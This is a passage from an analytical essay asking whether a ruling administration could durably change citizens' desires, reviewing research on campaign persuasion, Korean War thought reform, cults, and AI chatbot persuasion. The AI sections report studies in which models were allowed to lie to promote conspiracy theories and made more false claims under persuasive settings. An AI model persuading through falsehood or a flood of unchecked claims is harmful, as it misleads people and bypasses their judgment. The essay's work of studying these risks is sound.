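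### Do small effects mean that mass persuasion is weak?

Sceptics read this record as a sign that messages rarely change minds. Studies that followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s had already found that most ended up surer of their original opinions. For decades afterwards, political scientists spoke of the "minimal effects" of political communication. Sceptics argue that if rich parties with professional advertisers can hardly shift votes from one politician to another, nobody will persuade people to stop wanting to govern themselves.

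Field experiments contradict the simple form of a long-standing argument that campaigns only look weak because each side cancels out the other's work. The rival campaign doesn't know who was assigned to be contacted, so its replies reach the contacted and uncontacted groups alike. If the contact had worked, the two groups would still differ.

These experiments can't show how people would vote if they had only ever heard one side. Everyone in them lives among two parties, a free press and months of argument, so the researchers measure only what one more message adds. The evidence on whether competition weakens messages is mixed. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and Hitler's speeches helped him only in the one-sided campaign. But Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as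 elsewhere, and Kalla and Broockman's canvassers succeeded in a hard-fought primary. Competition alone doesn't seem to make a message fail, though it may when voters can also rely on party affiliation to decide.

Presidential candidates and well-known soup brands may also be unusually hard cases, because people already have opinions about them. In one study of a new yogurt, an extra commercial each week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought it. For households that had, the effect was a fifth as large and might have been zero. Opinions on single policies are also easier to change. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a campaign video of a minute or less raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 points, and AI chatbots raised it by 20.3. But the researchers measured support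 immediately afterwards, and nobody had argued the other side.

Small effects can still decide an election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News won the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, probably enough to matter in so close a race.

Propaganda may also work without changing anyone's mind. Listeners to a public broadcast learn what the authorities want and that their neighbours have heard it too. A Rwandan who already hated Tutsis might have learned from RTLM that he could kill without punishment and would not be acting alone. Counts of prosecutions can't distinguish this effect from persuasion.

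### When one party controls every channel

Competition matters much more under our administration, because nearly all the measurements of weak persuasion come from places where people could hear the other side, and the administration could prevent this. The Russian and German cases suggest that silencing the other side would help the administration by several points, perhaps more if it kept control for decades. No experiment has tested a complete monopoly, and people would still learn from their own experience and from each other.

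A monopoly also has a drawback, because everyone knows who is speaking. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that American newspapers between 1869 and 1928, which openly declared their party, had no significant effect on how people voted. They suggest that readers discounted a bias they knew about, but may not discount bias in media that claim to be neutral. An administration would therefore do better to run channels that looked independent.

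It is less clear whether the recall is a hard case for persuasion. It resembles a ballot measure in having no party label to guide voters, and campaigns do move votes on ballot measures. But voters would know the administration from living under it. People born later, who had never known another government, might have no settled view for a campaign to overcome.

Ordinary mass persuasion could plausibly win an election for the administration, but premise 2 requires it to persuade nearly everyone who could act. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want the recall, and each campaign reaches all of them and changes the minds of 8 per cent of those who still want it. After three campaigns, support is down to 47 per cent and the administration wins the vote. Cutting support to 1 per cent would take fifty campaigns, even if nobody changed back and the last supporters were as easy to persuade as the first.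 If each campaign persuaded 28 per cent, the highest estimate for Fox News, it would take thirteen.

The administration might not need to persuade people if it could keep them from acting together. It could announce every evening that hardly anyone was signing, and voters who believed this might not bother to sign. Entertainment could have a similar effect. One estimate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite is that turnout in congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points per decade when television spread across the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, probably because people gave up newspapers and radio, which carried more local news. But premise 1 would then fail, since these voters would still want the recall. The administration would have to keep every rival channel off the air for as long as it ruled, because even one honest count of the signatures could lead them to sign.

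## Coercive persuasion: brainwashing programmes and cults

If broadcasting left too many citizens still wanting the recall, the administration could lock them up, keep them away from anyone who agreed with them, and go on arguing for months. Unlike people listening to a broadcast, prisoners couldn't switch it off or ask a neighbour what really happened. This would be coercive persuasion, an attempt to change beliefs or loyalties by combining persuasion with confinement, isolation or pressure. It is popularly called brainwashing, and many people assume that it works. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey in which 78 per cent of 383 people in Nevada said they believed in it.

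### Where the word came from

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English-speaking readers in a 1950 newspaper article about China, where the Communist Party had taken power the year before. The party had long used the Chinese term for political re-education, according to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*, and Hunter made it sound far more sinister. Organisers of the programme, officially called thought reform, put prisoners, officials, students and teachers through long courses of group study, mutual criticism and written confession, aiming to make them believe what they wrote.

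The Korean War began the same year. Chinese and North Korean forces captured thousands of Americans, and instructors in the camps lectured them on capitalism and the war. Several dozen captured airmen signed confessions that they had dropped germ weapons on Korea. When the fighting stopped in 1953, a few prisoners announced that they would rather live in China than go home. With Hunter's word, the American public could explain these events by supposing that the Communists had found a way to take over people's minds.

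### How many prisoners stayed

The online archive Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans captured and interned in Korea. Of these, 2,701 (nearly two in five) died, 4,418 returned, and 21, or about one in 211 survivors, refused repatriation.

Twenty-three American prisoners at first refused repatriation, but two corporals, Claude Batchelor and Edward Dickenson, changed their minds within the 90 days allowed for reconsidering. *Former POWs say 'Down with McCarthyism'* reports that the army court-martialled both men, who served four and a half and three and a half years in prison. The other 21 received dishonourable discharges, which protected them from a court martial when most of them later came home. Picturing Black History reports that all but two had returned by some point in the 1960s. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that two Americans stayed, but that figure fits only the men who had still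 not returned years later, since 21 refused repatriation in 1953.

Even 21 is a poor count of converts. Clarence Adams, a black soldier who had grown up poor in segregated Memphis, had reasons to try another country apart from any indoctrination. Samuel Hawkins had enlisted at 16, was barely 20 when he chose not to go home, and was back by 1957. Some men may have refused to go home out of fear, because anyone who had made propaganda for his captors or informed on other prisoners could expect a trial in the United States. The count also misses anyone who went home with changed opinions and kept quiet about them.

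Refusal to go home is a poor measure of brainwashing. About two thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Nationalist Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China, according to the introduction to *The Hijacked War*. By that measure, the American side was about 140 times as successful at brainwashing as the Chinese. But many of these men had served in Nationalist armies before 1949, and in some compounds anti-Communist prisoners used violence against those who wanted to return. A prisoner's choice depended on what awaited him at home and who controlled his compound, as well as on what he had come to believe.

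### Compliance, collaboration, conversion

Compliance, collaboration and conversion in prisoners look much the same to guards, so only what happens after release can distinguish them. A prisoner who sits through a lecture and copies out the required essay has complied, while one who writes leaflets for the camp newspaper in return for better food has collaborated. A convert would still hold the new view once his captors could no longer reward or punish him.

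Most American prisoners seem to have gone no further than compliance. US Army researchers who later studied the conduct of a large group of returned men classed roughly 15 per cent as collaborators and 5 per cent as active resisters. The other 80 per cent had mostly tried to get by. The airmen withdrew their germ warfare confessions once they were home, though this evidence is also imperfect, since anyone who stood by such a confession risked prosecution.

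The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, tried to explain the rarer cases in which people did change. He borrowed three terms from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. In *unfreezing*, pressure undermines a person's confidence in their old beliefs and self-image until keeping those beliefs hurts more than giving them up. In *changing*, the person looks for relief and adopts a new view, often from someone nearby who already holds it, such as a cellmate. In *refreezing*, the new view becomes stable because it fits the rest of the person's character and people who matter to them keep confirming it.

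The last stage, refreezing, matters most for premise 3, durability. Captors can control the first two stages in prison, but refreezing continues after release, among family, workmates and friends. If these people think the new belief is absurd, the former prisoner has nobody to confirm it. On Schein's model, an American who came back from Korea was likely to drop any new beliefs he had picked up there. A Chinese official who completed a course of thought reform and returned to an office full of colleagues who had done the same was much better placed to keep his.

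In the mid-1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong who had been through thought reform: 25 Westerners, most of whom had been in Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese, many of them from special colleges for re-educating intellectuals. He sorted the Westerners' responses into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. He used the word "apparent" because some people who had resisted loudly turned out to have absorbed more than they knew, and some who talked like converts were already having doubts.

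Richardson reads the work of Schein and Lifton as showing that the techniques generally produced only compliance, even in the short term. He also points out how little evidence there was. Lifton described only 11 of his 40 subjects in detail, Schein's main study of imprisoned civilians covered 15 Americans, and neither group was representative.

The samples were small, but their bias towards people on whom thought reform failed probably matters more. Every Chinese person whom Lifton interviewed had left Communist China for Hong Kong. People on whom thought reform had worked would mostly have stayed, where he could not interview them. The Westerners had been expelled to societies that rejected what they had been taught. These studies are therefore good evidence that coercive persuasion fails on people who get away, but weak evidence about its effect on people who remain. Richardson himself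 notes that much of the thought reform in Lifton's book was partly voluntary, among Chinese people who wanted to join the new order.

### What the CIA looked for and did not find

The Central Intelligence Agency took the possibility of brainwashing seriously enough to start a secret research programme, MKUltra, in 1953. It wanted drugs and other means of controlling behaviour, above all to get the truth out of unwilling people and to protect its own agents from the same treatment. Most of what the public knows about MKUltra comes from financial records found in 1977 and a joint Senate hearing that August. At the hearing, the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, described 149 subprojects involving some 80 universities, hospitals, companies and other institutions.

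The CIA's research did great harm and produced very little control over people. Some subjects never knew they were part of an experiment, and Frank Olson, an Army scientist whom CIA officers had secretly drugged, fell to his death from a hotel window in November 1953. The agency conceded in an internal assessment that, as of 1960, it knew of no effective truth serum and no pill that would help to recruit an agent. Its officers could confuse, frighten and incapacitate people, but they could not reliably give someone a chosen belief or loyalty.

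Richard Helms had most of the files destroyed in early 1973, shortly before he left office as CIA director. The lost files could have contained evidence of success, but the agency wound the work down during the 1960s and early 1970s, which it probably would not have done if it had found a method that worked.

MKUltra provides no direct evidence about slower methods. Its researchers mostly looked for something that would act on one person in hours or days, whereas thought reform took months and worked through other people. Religious movements also work through other people, and the quantitative data on them are much better.

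### A thousand weekend guests

The Unification Church is a religious movement founded by the Korean Sun Myung Moon, whom its members regard as the Messiah. In the 1970s it recruited educated young people in Europe and America, who gave up their studies and careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners whom Moon chose for them. Newspapers called them Moonies and said they had been brainwashed, a claim that the sociologist Eileen Barker set out to test.

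Barker spent about two years negotiating terms. As she recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she wanted independent funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

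The workshops suited Barker's question because the church controlled almost everything about the setting. Her *In God's Name* describes a weekend cut off from the outside world, in which guests could hardly talk among themselves without a member listening, and someone was likely to go with them even to the bathroom. If the environment alone made converts, as the newspapers suggested, everyone who attended should have become a Unificationist.

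Almost nobody who attended the Unification Church workshops in Eileen Barker's study, *The Making of a Moonie*, became a lasting member. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of the book, gives her figures for how many joined and how many were still full-time members two years later, and Wikipedia's article on the book gives one for the end of the first year. At about the same time, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed a smaller group of 104 potential converts in the United States. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reports how many left after the first two days of a 21-day sequence and how many eventually joined.

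| Stage | London area, 1979 (Barker) | United States (Galanter) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Went on after the first two days | – | 29% |
| Joined | 10% (for more than a week) | 9% |
| Full-time members after one year | 5% | – |
| Full-time members after two years | 4% | – |

Other summaries of Barker's results give slightly different figures, but the differences are too small to change the conclusion. One gives 8 per cent instead of 10 for guests who joined for more than a week, and slightly under 4 per cent for those who were still members in 1981. These percentages also cover only people who had agreed to spend a weekend with the church, which most of those its members stopped in the street never did.

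The 10 per cent figure is about the same as the persuasion rate that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News, but Fox wanted viewers to vote differently, while the church wanted its guests to give it their whole lives. Defenders of the brainwashing idea compare the church's results with those of the preacher Billy Graham, whose rallies moved perhaps one person in a hundred to come forward, after which most went back to their jobs. They find it remarkable that almost 4 per cent of people who came for a weekend were still working full-time for the movement two years later. That is a powerful effect for a weekend, although the method would be useless to someone who needed to change every guest.

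Recruitment to Moon's church probably worked on people who were already inclined to join. Barker found that joiners were disproportionately middle-class idealists who hoped to improve the world and often sought a religious answer to its problems. They weren't unusually weak or suggestible. She met a few members who had joined after reading the movement's scripture, without attending any workshop. Deception also helped. According to Sexton, 18 per cent of American members said they had not realised until after joining that they were in Moon's church.

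Galanter found a different factor, people's ties outside the group. By the late stages of the American workshops, those who would join and those who would drop out believed the church's teachings to the same degree and felt equally close to the group, but the joiners had weaker ties to people outside it. Someone could accept the teachings and like the group but still leave because of those outside ties.

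### How quickly joiners leave

Barker's figures imply that about six in ten joiners had left within two years, and Barker says that the majority left of their own accord. The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine interviewed hundreds of young people who had joined a variety of intense groups, and wrote in *Radical Departures* (1984) that more than nine in ten returned home within two years. The Independent later repeated a figure of over 90 per cent for the Unification Church in particular, without naming the source, but that can't be right for Barker's cohort. Barker and Levine studied different groups, and the departure rate depends heavily on how long somebody has to stay before they count as having joined.

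Over longer periods the losses look very large. Richardson reports that more than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over about 25 years, and that it had about 3,000 adult members by the end. He adds that the Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members at once. That is fewer than one American in 20,000, though much of the public believed the movement could capture anyone.

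About half of the people who joined in Barker's cohort left in the first year, and about a fifth of those who remained left in the second. The percentages are rounded and come from two summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain. A drop of this kind is to be expected, because the least committed leave first. Life inside may also make people less likely to leave the longer they stay, and exit rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

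Surveys of former members suggest that some people stay in cults for many years. Langone (2005) compared his survey of 301 people from 101 groups with an earlier one, by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, of 426 people from 48 groups. Respondents had spent an average of 6.7 years in their groups in Langone's survey and 2.7 years in the earlier one, in which 44 per cent of respondents came from the Unification Church. In Langone's survey, 60 per cent had left without outside intervention. Neither survey used a random sample of former members, and neither covered people who never leave.

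### The dispute over brainwashing

The argument about these movements became bitter in the 1980s, partly because so much money and freedom depended on it. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. Former members sued, and a jury that believed in brainwashing might award millions. CESNUR's *Brainwashing and the Cults* traces the theory's rise in particular to the first successes of deprogramming, the trial of the kidnapped heiress Patty Hearst for joining her captors in a bank robbery, and the deaths of some 900 people at Jonestown in Guyana.

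Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, observed that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to defend the idea of brainwashing while sociologists tended to dismiss it, with exceptions on both sides. Clinicians saw unhappy former members, many of them deprogrammed, and sociologists spent their time with current members, who seemed fairly normal. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2019) notes that scholars who say "new religious movement" tend to be better disposed towards a group than those who say "cult".

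In the mid-1980s, an American Psychological Association task force under the psychologist Margaret Singer prepared a report on religious cults, psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986, *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*). The association's board for social and ethical responsibility refused to accept it in May 1987, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself, although opponents of the brainwashing theory have often cited the rejection as the profession's verdict.

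Critics had a good argument against the hard determinist version of the theory. Anthony and Robbins objected to treating a member under psychological pressure as if they were "as unambiguously under someone else's control as is a physical captive". Richardson, following them, contrasts this view with the softer determinism of Lifton and Schein, who had studied captives and found them still capable of resisting. If psychological pressure alone could control people, the prison camps in Korea, which added physical captivity, should have worked at least as well as a weekend with a cult in London.

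Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argued that brainwashing explains why members find it so hard to leave cults. He didn't use it to explain why they join, so he thought that low recruitment rates didn't count against it and that his colleagues had refuted a claim nobody needed to defend. He had been living in religious communes on and off since the mid-1960s, washing dishes and praying with the members, according to Allen (1998) in *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*. Langone credits him with reopening the debate, because sociologists had until then tended to attack the most extreme form of the idea.

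Suppose a member values life inside the group at *S* and life outside at *O*, and leaving would involve a loss of *C*. They leave only if *O* − *C* is greater than *S*. A member who has become miserable in the group, with *S* at 20 and *O* at 50, will still stay if *C* is above 30. Part of *C* may be practical, such as having no money or friends elsewhere. Zablocki was mostly interested in the psychological part that the group creates, such as the conviction that those who leave are damned, or the loss of the only self the member still recognises.

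Some scholars reply that none of this needs a special word, because research on abusive marriages already explains why people stay in relationships that harm them, and nobody calls those marriages brainwashing. Others have defended the concept by comparing it to a net, which exists even if most fish swim through it, and have said that mind control is defined by its conditions, whatever its results. This defence concedes too much, because a theory compatible with every possible rate of joining and leaving can't predict how many people a programme or cult will hold. Zablocki's version is better because it can be proved wrong, by showing that members who want to go leave as easily as people leave a job.

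The kind of success he describes also matters, because a member who wishes they were elsewhere but can't face leaving has not lost that desire. If the administration's citizens stayed away from the recall for this reason, the administration would have made acting harder without changing their desire, and premise 1 would be false for them. The exception is a penalty like damnation, which exists only because the member believes in it. In that case the group has changed a belief, which restrains the desire without removing it.

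### What exit rates can and cannot show

Barker found that most people resisted the church's methods and that most of those who joined later left. Her results refute newspaper claims that the methods were irresistible and irreversible. A weekend of flattery, lectures and supervision cannot turn everyone who attends into a lifelong follower.

The same figures do not show that human desires can't be durably changed at all, because every person in the table could go back to a country full of people who thought the Unification Church was ridiculous. Their parents wanted them home, universities would readmit them, and newspapers told them daily that they had made a mistake. Galanter's finding about outside ties suggests that this mattered a great deal. Under a world government, citizens would have no such place to return to. They could still change their minds about the recall, but only among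 neighbours who had been through the same programme, and Schein's model predicts that new beliefs last under those conditions.

Exit rates also group together very different members. Someone who leaves after ten days tells us little about someone who has stayed for ten years, and the administration would need to produce large numbers of the second kind. Barker got to know one such member, whom she calls Amy, over about ten years. In Barker's account, Amy was a well-educated woman in her early twenties who went to a yoga class, liked the group's work for orphans, moved in, and ended up in prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The change was gradual. The group discouraged close friendships and separated members who formed them, told her not to intellectualise when she had doubts, and sent her to a remote training centre in South America, where she was hungry, exhausted and sexually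 abused. She came to believe that the guru spoke to her in dreams, though he almost certainly didn't know she existed, and even then part of her disliked him.

So a committed member can go to extremes. But Amy recovered without a deprogrammer and is today, in Barker's words, a "mature and exemplary citizen". Her case can't establish how often members recover, but it does show that a deeply committed one can.

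The usual example is Jonestown, where over 900 members of the People's Temple died in November 1978 after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to drink poison. Barker warns against treating all those deaths as proof of devotion. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and adults squirted cyanide down the babies' throats. Jones also relied on guns, even though the settlement was in the jungle with nowhere nearby to go, and several people were shot as they tried to escape. Nobody knows how many of the rest died willingly.

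The limited evidence suggests that even raising children inside a movement often fails to produce lasting commitment, although they have no earlier set of desires to undo. About a quarter of a century after her first study, Barker found that the vast majority of the first cohort of children born to Unificationists had left their parents' religion. These children too grew up surrounded by people who believed other things, so the result is better evidence about the influence of families and small groups than about the influence of a state that runs the schools.

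Leaving a group is also a poor measure of what a person still believes. Barker reports that former members who left by themselves were consistently and considerably less hostile to the group than those whom deprogrammers had worked on. This suggests that many voluntary leavers walked away from the daily life without rejecting everything they had learned there. A person might stop selling flowers and still think that Moon had been right about marriage. Such a belief could be useful or useless to the administration, depending on what it was.

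Deprogramming may have produced the hostility of the others, because it was itself coercive persuasion. Deprogrammers confined people, isolated them from their friends and argued until they gave in. Richardson cites research by Solomon, who found that people often came out believing their deprogrammers' account, including the claim that they had been brainwashed. But Barker says that kidnapped members frequently went back to their movement "more fanatical than before" and no longer trusted their parents. No one seems to have measured how common each outcome was in a proper cohort, as Barker did with the workshops. When deprogramming worked, it resembled Schein's refreezing, because members went home to families who had loved them before they joined and who confirmed the new account every day.

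Cults ask far more of people than the administration would. Moon wanted them to give up their careers and work without pay, and Amy's guru wanted hijackers, whereas the administration needs only acquiescence. The American prisoners in Korea show how much easier acquiescence is to get. Four in five neither resisted nor collaborated to any great extent, and they gave their captors little trouble. But they still wanted to go home, and nearly all of them did when they were released.

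## Conversational AI as a persuader

A prison camp is expensive to run, and everyone inside knows its purpose. Our administration could instead give each voter an AI that would discuss the recall with her and answer her objections as she raised them. Mercier doubted that such personal argument would scale, but researchers have since tried it on tens of thousands of people. Within a single conversation, AI has been more persuasive than the record of campaigns and advertising would suggest.

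### Arguing with believers

The first result to attract wide attention concerned conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought people held these beliefs to satisfy psychological needs, and so resisted evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence had been too weak and too general. As Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes, they asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, so someone who had rated it at 80 out of 100 would typically end up near 64. It fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

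The published data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the expression of concern that the journal *Science* issued in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a mistake in merging files had added stray rows to the public dataset. The finding still looks sound. On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers and the reduction remains about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

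GPT-4 Turbo may have succeeded because it was mostly arguing for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of conversation moved average belief substantially. People also found the model that promoted the conspiracy more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. The truth had some advantage, since arguing against the theories produced more very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the false persuasion.

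### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of an AI system matter most for persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

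The table gives the gain in percentage points from several changes that the researchers tried.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, trained differently by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
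| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |

Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Model size therefore mattered less than post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the trained model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. A government could not easily keep such a method to itself. Anyone with a modest budget, including the organisers of the recall, could build a persuader unless the administration also controlled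 the computers.

Telling a model to use techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or the patient questioning of "deep canvassing", worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

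### Candidates and advertisements

Voters usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about single policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had about 2,300 participants. In it, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as far as a typical advertisement, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

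An effect four times that of a typical advertisement is still fairly small. Coppock and colleagues found that a typical advertisement moves a candidate's rating by a little over 1 point out of 100, which suggests the chatbot moved it by perhaps 4 or 5. But the participants knew what the AI was trying to do (Nature Asia, 2025). They may have discounted its arguments for that reason, as the vigilance theory predicts, but the arguments still had some effect.

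Chatbots may have quickly become more persuasive. An earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models, every chatbot was more persuasive than the advertisement on immigration. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of people to the side they argued for, against an estimated 5.9 per cent for an advertisement from the earlier experiment. In a second round that November, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. These figures count people who switched to supporting a position, so they aren't comparable with changes on a scale from 0 to 100.

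The comparison also gave the chatbots more time with each person. An advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. This may explain some of the chatbots' advantage. The advantage would still matter to an administration with unlimited chatbots, but the comparison can't show that AI argues better than a person who has the same time.

### Against people paid to win

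*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with a thirty-second advertisement. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to be persuaded and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and was then paired at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unpolitical. They conversed in writing, typically for 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

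The researchers began with ordinary online workers. To find more talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for. The four best persuaders in each group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

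| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
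| 43 of the same debaters, coached | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | – | 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average from the first two experiments. When the researchers pooled all three, the AI figure was slightly lower, 4.6 points above the uncoached debaters'.

The researchers coached the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. After the coaching, their messages were 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more factual claims. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could easily have been due to chance.

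Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The most persuasive was a coached debater, whose effect of 9.9 points was 4 points below the AI's.

The written format favored the AI, though, because canvassers and debaters are used to persuading people by speaking. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers. The persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. All of them were strangers to the people they wrote to. A friend might do better, as might a canvasser talking to someone in person.

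In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

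### Many claims, very fast

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Over a conversation, the AI made about 37 checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a policy in another country.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the AI's instructions until its messages were about as long as a debater's, and delaying each reply by about 92 seconds. The AI then made about 12 claims per conversation, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'.

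Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about half that much lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders.

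The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with about the same gain in persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, went with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 10 points would take over 500 claims in one conversation, more than anyone would read.

It is less clear why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. If so, the AI would be bypassing their judgment, and its influence would be closer to manipulation than to honest argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections,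 so the experiment didn't vary the number of claims alone.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they gave their chatbots the instruction to use facts and evidence that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Overall, it made no difference. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. In the transcripts, heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion, but urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was. The link with urging action is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded. The GPT-5 result is stronger evidence because it comes from random assignment. A high rate of claims probably explains most of the AI's lead over the debaters, but telling a model to use facts won't reliably make it more persuasive.

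### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. Its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But claims were usually less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

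In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people hardly noticed false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. These results are a problem for the theory of open vigilance, because few people know enough about a subject like housing policy abroad for a plausible false figure to contradict something they already know.

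Requiring accuracy can still make an AI system less persuasive by restricting the claims it can use. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, presumably because few facts support them. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. An accuracy rule would not hinder our administration much if it had in fact shortened the hospital waiting lists. It could fill every conversation with true statements about hospitals and leave out whatever it had done badly.

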